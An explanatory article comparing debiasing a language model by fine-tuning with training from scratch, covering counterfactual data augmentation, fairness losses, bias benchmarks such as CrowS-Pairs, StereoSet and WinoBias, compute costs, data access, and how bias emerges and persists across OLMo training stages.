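# Debiasing a language model by fine-tuning or by training from scratch: what the starting point changes

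## What debiasing is and where in training it can begin

A language model is a program that learns from very large collections of human writing to assign probabilities to text. Some of the patterns it learns are associations about people, such as which jobs go with which pronouns or which adjectives go with which nationalities. Debiasing means changing the model, or the data and objective used to train it, to weaken these associations while preserving its language ability.

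"Bias" here means a systematic difference in how a model associates or treats demographic groups. A model shows biased association when, for example, it gives "he" a higher probability than "she" in a sentence about a surgeon, and biased treatment when it gives different scores to two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Both are narrower than unfairness in society, which also depends on who uses a system, for what purpose, and who is harmed by its errors. For this reason, *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes its results in terms of "gendered correlations" rather than "gender bias" or "fairness". A lower bias score means only that a correlation has shrunk on the words and sentences of one test.

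### The stages of training

A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. They start out random, with no information about language or people. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts them step by step so that the model predicts text better. Models such as GPT-2 predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), while models such as BERT, which much of the debiasing research uses, fill in hidden words within a sentence. BERT's pre-training ran for one million steps.

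Many developers now add mid-training, a shorter period of the same kind of prediction on a smaller, more selective body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows bias from stage to stage in OLMo 2, an open model family whose post-training has three parts: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Whoever deploys the model may then fit it to a task, either by fine-tuning it on labelled examples or by writing a prompt, which does not change the weights.

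Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Debiasing can begin from any of them, or from no checkpoint at all.

| Starting point | What the weights already hold | How debiasing proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Nothing | Altered data or an altered objective from the first step (training from scratch) |
| Checkpoint from partway through pre-training | Part of what pre-training teaches | The remaining steps use the altered data or objective |
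| Finished base model | All of pre-training | Continued pre-training, or fine-tuning with a debiasing measure |
| Finished assistant | Pre-training and post-training | Further fine-tuning or preference tuning |

Some debiasing methods have no starting point in training because they don't change the model's weights. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compares five techniques, one of which, Self-Debias, only lowers the probability of certain words while the model generates text.

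### Changing the objective

A training objective, or loss, is a number that training tries to make small. Debiasing through the objective adds a second term to it:

L = L_LM + λ · L_fair

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually occurred. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.25, the loss on it is about 1.39. L_fair is the fairness loss, which is large when the model treats demographic groups differently and zero when it treats them alike, by the designer's chosen definition of "alike". The idea is older than today's language models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, credit Kamishima and colleagues with adding a penalty on biased predictions to a simple classifier in 2011 and 2012.

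Suppose L_fair is the squared difference between ln p("he") and ln p("she") in sentences about doctors. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2, the difference is ln 3, or 1.10, and the penalty is 1.21. The weight λ determines how much this counts. At λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.12 to a language-modelling loss of perhaps 3, so it influences training only slightly. At λ = 10 it adds 12, and training will reduce it even if the model becomes much worse at predicting text. λ = 0 is the natural control because it leaves only ordinary training.

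The designer has to decide where the penalty applies. After "the woman said that", "she" is the better prediction, so a penalty there would only damage the model. The same λ also has a different effect depending on where training starts. Random weights give nearly equal probability to every word, so the penalty in the example begins close to zero and grows only if the association starts to form. In a finished model, the association already exists and the penalty has to undo it.

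### Changing the data

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) edits the training text and leaves the objective unchanged. In an example from Meade and colleagues, CDA copies the sentence "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe" and changes "he" to "she" in the copy. Lu and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 with a list of 124 gendered word pairs, according to *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019).

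Two-sided CDA trains the model on both the original sentences and the swapped copies, while one-sided CDA trains it on the swapped copies alone. Suppose a corpus has 80 sentences in which a doctor is "he" and 20 in which a doctor is "she". Two-sided CDA yields 100 of each, but one-sided CDA yields 20 with "he" and 80 with "she", which reverses the original skew. A model trained from random weights on the one-sided corpus would learn the reverse stereotype, so one-sided CDA makes sense only to counteract associations that a model already has. Webster and colleagues used it that way, for an additional phase of pre-training on top of public models, and used two-sided CDA when they trained from scratch. One-sided CDA moved their bias measures further but sometimes overshot, leaving a correlation in the opposite direction. Two-sided CDA can also be applied to a model that is already trained. The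 same team applied it to a public BERT checkpoint in an experiment that swapped first names, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package for debiasing, makes it the default.

Swapping gendered words by rule can introduce errors. English "her" corresponds sometimes to "him" and sometimes to "his", so swapping the words in "her teacher was proud of her" correctly requires grammatical analysis. A naive swap also changes "queen" to "king" but leaves the name "Elizabeth" unchanged. Some results are nonsense, such as "he has hot flashes because of menopause", an example in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), which also notes the cost of training on an enlarged corpus. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes a variant called counterfactual data substitution, which avoids enlarging the corpus by replacing gendered terms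 in place with some probability instead of duplicating sentences.

### Scores taken from the model itself

An intrinsic measure is a bias score taken directly from the language model, before the model is adapted to a task. The two most common are CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

In *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers in the United States write pairs of sentences that differ only in the words naming a group. For instance, "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" is paired with the same sentence about people who live in mansions. The set holds 1,508 pairs across nine types of bias. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% is neutral. BERT scored 60.5% in the original paper.

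Such a score is more reliable when it is based on more pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. With all 1,508 pairs, the margin falls to about 2.5 points either way. But only 262 of the pairs concern gender, the usual target of debiasing, and for those the margin is about 6 points, which is larger than many published improvements.

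StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), covers gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers three continuations of a context: one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one unrelated. The stereotype score works as in CrowS-Pairs, with 50% as neutral. Because a model that chose at random would have a perfect stereotype score, StereoSet also has a language modelling score, which is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one. The combined score multiplies the language modelling score by min(ss, 100 − ss)/50, where ss is the stereotype score. A model with a language modelling score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 72, and a random one gets 50. Measuring language modelling matters in practice, since Meade and colleagues found that better bias scores after debiasing often came with worse language modelling.

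The benchmark items vary in quality. When Nangia and colleagues had new annotators check samples, the annotators judged 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62% of the StereoSet ones valid. Later critics found many items in such benchmarks that do not clearly express a stereotype. The items also reflect American stereotypes. Papers differ, too, in what they report as the CrowS-Pairs score. Nangia and colleagues compare the probability of the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ, so that a sentence does not score higher just because it contains a common name like John. Meade and colleagues score the differing words instead, and Yahia and colleagues use a revised version of the dataset. Scores from different papers therefore cannot be safely compared.

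Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, found that ten open models preferred the stereotyped continuation on an average of 63% of 362 English items, most of them from StereoSet. When Kumar reworded the items without changing their meaning, the average hardly changed, but the models made the same choice only about 70% of the time. When he translated the items, the average moved toward neutral, but scores on individual items were as far from neutral as before. An average score near 50% can therefore come from a model with no strong preferences or from one whose strong preferences cancel out.

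### Scores taken from a task

An extrinsic measure tests for bias in how a model performs a task. The classic task is coreference resolution, deciding whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger et al., 2018) introduced the Winogender test, built from 120 sentence templates about 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". The pronoun refers to the paramedic, whether it is "she" or "he". A neural system from that time gave different answers for the two pronouns in 13% of such pairs, and a rule-based system did so in 68%.

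The usual summary is a correlation coefficient, r, between how readily the system links "she" to each occupation and the percentage of women in that occupation in US employment statistics. Rudinger and colleagues first subtract the figure for "he" from the figure for "she". If the system leans toward "she" for occupations with more women, such as nursing, and away from it for those with fewer, such as carpentry, r approaches 1. It is near 0 if the system's choices are unrelated to the statistics, and negative if the system links "she" more readily to occupations with fewer women. Webster and colleagues measured an r of 0.37 for the large version of BERT and 0.50 for the large version of ALBERT, a related model, though the two were almost equally accurate on the underlying task.

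r measures only how closely the pattern follows the statistics, not how large the differences are, so a gap of one percentage point and a gap of fifty can give the same value. A system that favoured "he" equally for every occupation would show no correlation.

WinoBias, by Zhao and colleagues, measures a gap in accuracy instead. Its 3,160 sentences cover 40 occupations, and a system passes if it resolves pronouns equally well when the answer fits the stereotype and when it goes against it. On the harder type of sentence, a neural system scored 74.9 with the stereotype and 47.7 against it (on F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100). After retraining with gender-swapped text, anonymised names and debiased word vectors, it scored 62.4 and 60.3. The gap shrank from 27.2 points to 2.1 because one score fell and the other rose, while the average stayed at about 61.3.

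Rudinger and colleagues warn that their test can demonstrate bias but cannot prove its absence. In *WINOPRON*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) also found typing errors in the test, template pairs that were not properly parallel, and too few templates for some pronoun forms. While 89 templates use forms like "he" and "she", only 4 use forms like "him". Systems scored about 10 F1 points lower on the corrected version, partly because it contains many more of the "him" and "her" cases, which were harder for every system.

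### When the measures disagree

Intrinsic bias scores take little computation, but they don't always predict a model's bias in a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two across hundreds of trained models, using an intrinsic measure based on distances between word vectors, and found no reliable relationship. They advise testing the application itself. Delobelle and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that some intrinsic measures tracked bias in classifying biographies by profession fairly well, but CrowS-Pairs tracked it less well.

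Part of the disagreement comes from comparing mismatched measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the Goldfarb-Tarrant analysis with both measures aimed at the same bias, and found moderate to high correlations for WinoBias but little or none for hate-speech detection. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same metric before and after prompting, and found that gender bias by occupation correlated at 0.94 or more in four large models. This is strong evidence that prompting does not remove bias, but weaker evidence that intrinsic scores predict behaviour in general, because the weights and test sentences were the same in both measurements.

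The link between a model's associations and its decisions again looks weak when the task really changes. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured how strongly eight current models associate certain Chilean surnames with high status, and then whether those surnames changed the models' decisions on otherwise identical applications. The correlation between the two across models was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but some of the strongest associations came with practically no effect on decisions.

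Extrinsic tests also disagree with one another. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten of them on ten frontier models. Eight detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance, partly because each test had only 12 to 40 items. Scores on BBQ, a widely used question-answering test of stereotypes, barely differed between models because nearly all of them now give the neutral answer.

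BBQ also fails early in training. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often could not produce a valid answer to its questions, even with five worked examples in the prompt. To compare starting points partway through pre-training, researchers therefore have to rely on intrinsic scores or first fine-tune every checkpoint on a task. Results after fine-tuning mix the model's own bias with any bias in the task data.

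## Why most debiasing starts from an existing model

Most debiasing research starts from a finished model that someone else trained. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, attribute this to the cost of retraining. For large models, retraining costs far more than fine-tuning. But people also start from finished models because they cannot get the original training data, or because they want to keep what the model can already do or produce results that others can compare with their own.

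### What each route costs

Developers measure training compute in GPU-hours or TPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of the base version of BERT. Each took about 1,728 TPU-hours, or four and a half days on 16 chips.

Webster and colleagues trained the large version both ways on the same TPU configuration. Training from scratch on gender-swapped text took 36 hours for one million steps. Training a public checkpoint for another 100,000 steps, with a changed setting instead of changed text, took 3.5 hours. Each step took about the same time either way, so the saving came from running a tenth as many steps.

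The gap is much wider with current models because pre-training has become much longer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours for each stage of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI's successor to OLMo 2. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, has a similar breakdown. The table below combines two projects on models with 70 billion parameters (weights). *Apertus* (2025) describes the pre-training of an open model. In *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025), Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues debiased a Japanese model called Swallow using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

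| Model | Pre-training | Later training of the finished model | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 36 hours | 3.5 hours (100,000 further steps) | 10 |
| EngGPT2 | 235,000 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours (all post-training) | 60 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 234,475 GPU-hours | 225 GPU-hours (preference tuning) | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1,050,287 GPU-hours | 775 GPU-hours (preference tuning) | 1,400 |
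| Two 70B models | 6 million GPU-hours (Apertus) | 36 GPU-hours (debiasing Swallow) | 170,000 |

The Olmo 3 runs in the third column had general aims, but a debiasing run of the same kind and size would cost about as much. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), estimates that training the 32B reasoning model from start to finish cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the Swallow run would have cost $72.

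Fine-tuning on more text takes more compute, though still little compared with training from scratch. *PRIDE* (2025) describes a LoRA run to reduce anti-LGBTQIA+ bias that used 3.1 million sentences and took about 100 GPU-hours. Continued pre-training can take far more. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 76,000 GPU-hours for adapting a 70B Llama model to Southeast Asian languages with another 200 billion tokens.

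The practical difference is smaller than these ratios suggest, because they cover only the final run. Morrison and colleagues found that 97.1% of the compute for preference tuning went to experiments and other development work, compared with 68.5% for pre-training. Across both sizes of Olmo 3, the final pre-training runs used about 660 times as much compute as the final preference-tuning runs. With development included, the ratio falls to about 61. A debiasing team that tries thirty values of λ also has to do thirty training runs. Webster and colleagues searched over three values for each of two settings. If they ran all nine combinations at 3.5 hours each, the search took 31.5 hours, nearly as long as training from scratch.

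Cost is also a poor reason to start from an existing model when the model is small. *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Gira, Zhang and Lee, 2022) justifies its approach partly by the millions of dollars it takes to train a model "such as GPT-2 or GPT-3", but it debiases the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports using 233 GPU-hours to pre-train a model eight times that size on 32 billion tokens, which would cost under $500 at the rate above. Such a model is much weaker than Olmo 3, which was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, but it is good enough for many experiments on how bias develops.

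A developer who is about to pre-train a model anyway only has to add the debiasing measure. With CDA, this means preparing the swapped text and perhaps training for longer. CDA made Trhlik and colleagues' corpus about 59% larger, but a developer can keep the number of training steps fixed, as Webster and colleagues did. The bigger concern is that a measure that damages the model may waste the whole training run. Testing the measure on small models first reduces that risk.

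### Access to the training data

To retrain a particular model with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), a team needs the text that the model learned from. It also needs the training code to train a control model without CDA, so that it can separate the effect of debiasing from the effects of other changes.

Developers of most popular models release neither the training code nor data that outsiders could replicate. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosing how pre-training was done. It classed 27 of them as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights but the developer shares little else. This group includes the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral models. None of the 27 met the criteria for training code or replicable data, and only one met the criterion for naming its main public datasets.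 All 14 open-source releases, which include OLMo, Pythia, BLOOM and Apertus, met the criteria for code and replicable data.

That split is partly true by definition, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to sort the models. Their comparisons of successive releases are more informative. Disclosure fell in 11 of the 24 and rose in only six. For example, the first Llama report lists its data sources and the proportion taken from each, but later ones do not.

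Access to similar training data may not be enough either. Sellam and colleagues worked at Google, where BERT was developed, but could not use its exact training data. They used a newer collection made by the same method, and could not fully reproduce the original model's performance whether they trained for one or two million steps. If they had added a debiasing measure and compared the result with the original BERT, some of the difference would not have come from the debiasing.

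Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it needs only the weights and some suitable text. Gira and colleagues used 3,680 sentences. For anyone who wants to debias a particular open-weight model, access is therefore a stronger reason than cost to fine-tune. A company with enough money could pre-train a model on its own corpus, but that would produce a different model, with different abilities and biases, rather than a less biased version of Llama.

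### Keeping the model's abilities

Anyone who retrains an assistant's base model also has to repeat the post-training, so it is reasonable to want to keep the existing model. For Olmo 3 32B, the stages specific to the instruction-following version took 7,128 GPU-hours, and those specific to the reasoning version took 96,561.

Fine-tuning can, however, make a capable model less capable. In their preferred version, Gira and colleagues updated less than 1% of GPT-2's weights to avoid "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data. Even when they updated every weight, the model's language modelling score on StereoSet did not fall (it was 91.1 before and 91.2 after), but that score is too coarse to show more specific losses.

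Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether debiasing harms abilities more closely related to the bias itself. Their Japanese test pairs questions that a model should decline to answer with questions that it should answer from cultural knowledge. For example, if Suzuki was violent towards Sato, and one is a man and the other a woman, the model has no basis for saying which is which. But if Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san at the ages of three and seven, the model should infer that Sato is female, because boys celebrate this festival at five. Fine-tuning Swallow on questions from BBQ lowered its bias score, but also its accuracy on the cultural questions.

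This result came from one model and one fine-tuning method, but the team saw a similar pattern when it used prompts to reduce bias in ten models. In the prompting experiments, accuracy on a general commonsense test mostly changed little, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage. Preserving abilities is therefore a good reason to start from a finished model only if the developer tests the abilities that debiasing is most likely to affect.

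### Comparing results on a shared checkpoint

Another reason to use public checkpoints is that if two teams debias the same copy of BERT, differences between their results cannot come from different starting weights. Sellam and colleagues credit the use of shared checkpoints with making research cheaper and direct comparisons easier.

The main weakness of starting from a public checkpoint, as the MultiBERTs paper explains, is that the checkpoint comes from one pre-training seed, and another run of the same procedure can produce a model that behaves differently. A method that works on the public BERT may therefore owe part of its success to that particular copy. MultiBERTs released all 25 of its models, along with 140 checkpoints from partway through training, so that others could test a method on several starting points without paying for pre-training. Researchers can therefore use more than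 one public checkpoint and still compare their results.

### Who can choose the starting point

An employer that screens job applications with a commercial model cannot change how the model was pre-trained. The employer's options for debiasing it depend on what the developer has released.

| Position | Random weights | Checkpoint from partway through | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
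| Group with an open corpus and code | Yes, at sizes it can afford | Yes, if the developer published checkpoints | Yes |
| User of downloadable weights | Only by building a different model | Rarely | Yes |
| User of an API | No | No | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider has one |

OLMo and DataDecide, a suite of small models that the Allen Institute for AI pre-trained on different corpora, put researchers in the second position. The difference between the last two rows matters even for people who only want to fine-tune. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), which is about systematic errors in forecasts rather than social bias, uses the open-weight model Qwen3-32B because researchers could not retrain the parameters of proprietary models behind an API. When a provider sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can usually supply examples but cannot add their own fairness loss.

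### The argument for studying training instead

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) think that the field relies too much on repairing finished models. Their paper's title, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, borrows a phrase from film-making, where a crew may leave a problem on set for the editors to correct. Biderman and colleagues argue that AI researchers ask how to fine-tune an unwanted behaviour away when they should ask why training produced it.

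One argument against repairing an existing model is that the repairs are fragile. Safety fine-tuning can fail after further training on harmless data, or when a user rephrases a request in the past tense. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures without changing the model. There is also evidence that bias from pre-training persists through fine-tuning.

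Biderman and colleagues want a theory of training that would let developers predict a bias before a run, correct it during the run, and eventually design training to avoid it. They consider fairness research a long way from this. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training data is not enough, and according to Biderman and colleagues, no current training method achieves the goal.

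This example supports their call for research, but it also weakens the case for retraining today. If nobody can work out which data would produce the desired result, training from scratch is also trial and error, and each trial costs far more. The DALL-E 2 example is also limited evidence about fine-tuning, because rewriting prompts doesn't change the model's weights.

Most people with a biased model can only repair it. Someone who uses a model through an API needs a fix now, and could not apply a theory of training even if one existed. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them. Their argument applies mainly to laboratories and to researchers with open corpora, who can change how models learn. Training a small model takes a few hundred GPU-hours, so the compute required is no longer a good reason for these researchers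 not to study training.

### What to do from each position

The first step for any reader is to measure bias in the task the model will perform, since a general benchmark may not predict it. The next step depends on what the reader controls.

1. A user of an API should run that test on several models before choosing one, and then try different prompts. Removing names and other demographic details from the input may help where the task does not need them. The user should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model.

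2. A user of downloadable weights can fine-tune, and should budget for many trial runs. An untreated control will show how much of any improvement comes from the debiasing measure and how much from further training alone. The user should also test abilities related to the bias, such as legitimate inferences about gender or age.

3. A group with an open corpus and code should try the measure from scratch on a small model, with a control. If it works, the group can apply it to a larger model from a checkpoint partway through pre-training, or from random weights if it can afford the run.

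4. A frontier laboratory can repair its current model in post-training while it tests changes to the data or objective on small models. It has to choose among those changes before the next large pre-training run begins, when adding one costs least.

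## The bias a pre-trained model brings with it

Before debiasing a checkpoint, a team needs to know which associations it holds, how strong they are, and whether later training has already changed them. Several studies of open model families show when bias appears and how much of it survives ordinary post-training.

### When bias appears

Yahia and colleagues scored more than 780 checkpoints from the OLMo 2, Pythia and DataDecide families. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the bias score rose most steeply within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training, and then levelled off. The table gives this model's scores on the revised CrowS-Pairs, in percent.

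| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 20.7 |
| Step 10,000 | 54.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
| Step 130,000 | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 43.2 |
| End of pre-training (step 1,907,359) | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 43.2 |
| End of mid-training | 59.7 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 41.4 |
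| Finished assistant | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 44.1 |

Almost two-thirds of the rise during pre-training took place in the first 10,000 steps, which covered about 21 billion of the 4 trillion training tokens. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through pre-training therefore already has most of the bias this test can detect. A team that wants to start before the bias forms needs a checkpoint from the first one percent or so of pre-training, and these are scarce. The main OLMo 2 1B run has only six from before step 30,000, although the developers also released a separate early run, from the same initial weights, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

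The first row of the table shows that a model can score far from the supposedly neutral 50% before any training. With random weights, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of the religion pairs. The cause is probably the scoring method, which divides each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens for its length scores higher. The starting scores therefore affect how to interpret the final ones. The final religion score of 43.2% is mildly anti-stereotyped relative to 50%, but more than double its starting value. The gender score rose by only 7.8 points to reach 64.7%. Subtracting the starting score is not an exact correction, because this distortion may shrink as a model learns to predict text. Scoring a randomly initialised copy of the model is still worthwhile,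 since it takes very little compute and shows how far the test itself is from neutral.

Bias and language ability rose together at first. Across the 40 pre-training checkpoints of the main run, the CrowS-Pairs bias score had a correlation of 0.90 with performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise early in training will correlate. The later checkpoints are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the training that improved the model's ability added little to its CrowS-Pairs score. Between step 130,000 and the end of pre-training, accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 32% to 37%, while the bias score rose by only 1.6 points.

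### The link to word co-occurrence

Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model picks up stereotypes in the same way as it learns the rest of language, from which words tend to occur near each other. To test this, they measured how strongly the training text links the words in each benchmark item, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v)) ]

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of two words, and P(u, v) is the frequency with which they occur close together, here within 40 words of each other. If the words occur independently, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each extra point means they occur together twice as often.

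One of the paper's examples pairs the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" with a counterpart that uses "diligent". Suppose a corpus of 10 million words contains "Italy" 10,000 times, "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 1,000 times. By the formula, the number of co-occurrences expected by chance is 2 for "Italy" and "lazy" (10,000 × 2,000 / 10 million) and 1 for "Italy" and "diligent". If the actual counts are 16 and 2, the PMI values are log₂ 8 = 3 and log₂ 2 = 1. The difference of 2 means the corpus favours the stereotype, even after accounting for "lazy" being more common than "diligent".

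The researchers calculated this difference for every item and measured its rank correlation with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation in the untrained models. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. In OLMo 2, it stayed fairly stable through the rest of pre-training and mid-training, and post-training largely preserved it.

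This is better evidence than the parallel rise in bias and ability, because it predicts which items a model will be biased on. It still doesn't prove that the co-occurrences cause the bias, since words that often appear together in a corpus are usually connected there in other ways too. A stronger test would be to train the same model on text in which the co-occurrences have been changed, as CDA changes them for gendered words.

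### Tracing bias inside the model

The last rows of the table suggest that ordinary post-training hardly changes the overall score. But two models can have the same score for different reasons, so Yahia and colleagues also looked at where in the model the preference arises. They used activation patching, a method that damages a model's computation and then repairs one piece of it at a time. An activation is the set of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer.

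Each test uses a pair of sentences, such as the two about Italy, and involves three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences normally. The researchers save every activation and record how much more probable the stereotyped sentence is than the other one.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's input for the word "Italy". The model can no longer read the word properly, so some of its preference disappears.
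3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation. If the preference returns, that activation carries information on which the bias depends.

They express the result as the share of the lost preference that comes back:

recovered share = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B had a gender-bias preference of 0.241 without noise, measured as a difference in average log-probability per token. Adding noise reduced the preference to 0.145. Restoring the subject word's activation at the first layer recovered 70% of that drop, bringing the preference back to about 0.21.

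Repeating this at every layer produces a curve that shows where the bias-related information is. The researchers compared the curves before and after post-training for three types of bias in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In most of the nine comparisons, the curves never differed by more than 0.1, and the largest gap in any of them was 0.17. The strength of the preference changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it fell by 2% to 4% in all three, too little to distinguish from no change.

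Post-training could change how the model encodes the information even if the curves stay similar. To test this, the team also patched between models, inserting a clean activation from the base model into the assistant's corrupted run, and then the reverse. If post-training had changed the encoding, an activation from the other model should repair the run less than one from the same model. At the subject word in the first layer, the two effects differed by at most 0.024.

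That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first layer comes straight after the input and post-training had barely changed the weights in any of the three models. In OLMo 2, the typical weight matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with its version before post-training, where 1 means the same direction. Borrowed activations worked about as well at later layers, which is stronger evidence.

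The method also leaves much of the bias unexplained. In the OLMo 2 example, adding noise reduced a preference of 0.241 by only 0.096, so the curves trace about 40% of the preference, and the other 60% remains despite the noise. The safest conclusion is that, in small models, ordinary post-training leaves the traceable part of the bias where it was.

### More women, but the same stereotypes

A study of what assistants write seems to conflict with this. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of Olmo 3 7B to write short stories about fictional workers. The versions were the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the prompt gave the worker's occupation and education but not their gender, and a second model classified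 the gender of the character in each of the 9,600 stories.

Every later version wrote about women more often than the base model did. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. These figures are odds ratios, and the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If the base model wrote about a woman half the time (odds of 1), the final version would do so 76% of the time (odds of 3.14).

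The occupational stereotypes persisted. Over all four versions, the odds that a character was female were about 7 times as high for a nurse as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist. The models wrote about women more often than US employment statistics would predict, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

These results fit with those of Yahia and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Suppose that a base model writes 80% of its nurses and 5% of its carpenters as women. Multiplying the odds of a woman by 3.14 raises these figures to 93% and 14%. The average share of women rises from 43% to 53%, a large change in what users read. But a test that records only the more common gender for each job would give the same result before and after, since nurses are still mostly women and carpenters mostly men. The ratio between the odds for the two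 jobs is also unchanged. Post-training can therefore shift the overall share of women in a model's output while preserving the pattern across occupations.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet applied both measures to the same model. The details of the odds ratios also need some care:

- The 95% intervals for the three later versions overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62). The difference from the base model is clear, but the steady rise from stage to stage is less certain.
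- The base model cannot follow instructions, so it received the opening of a first-person text to continue, while the other versions received a request. Some of the first jump may come from the change of prompt.
- The statistical model assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same factor for every occupation. The odds ratios therefore cannot show whether stereotypes weakened in some jobs. The evidence that they persisted comes from the separate rates for each occupation.

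In a second experiment, Gadhia and colleagues stated the person's gender and found that post-training reversed a gap in how varied the stories were. The base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men. Post-training made the stories about men considerably more varied but had much less effect on those about women. A team that measures only the base model would miss this reversal.

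### From the corpus to the assistant

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced the same kind of bias from the training text to the models' output. They used the first generation of OLMo and its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the base model and two post-trained versions generate more than 3 million texts about the same occupations.

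Their main score is the average distance from an even split. It is 0 if men and women appear equally often in every occupation and 0.5 if each occupation has only one gender. The corpus scored 0.25 and the base model 0.35, which suggests that the model amplified the imbalance in its data. But part of the increase may come from a difference in counting, because the team discarded any generated text that mentioned both genders but counted gendered words one by one in the corpus.

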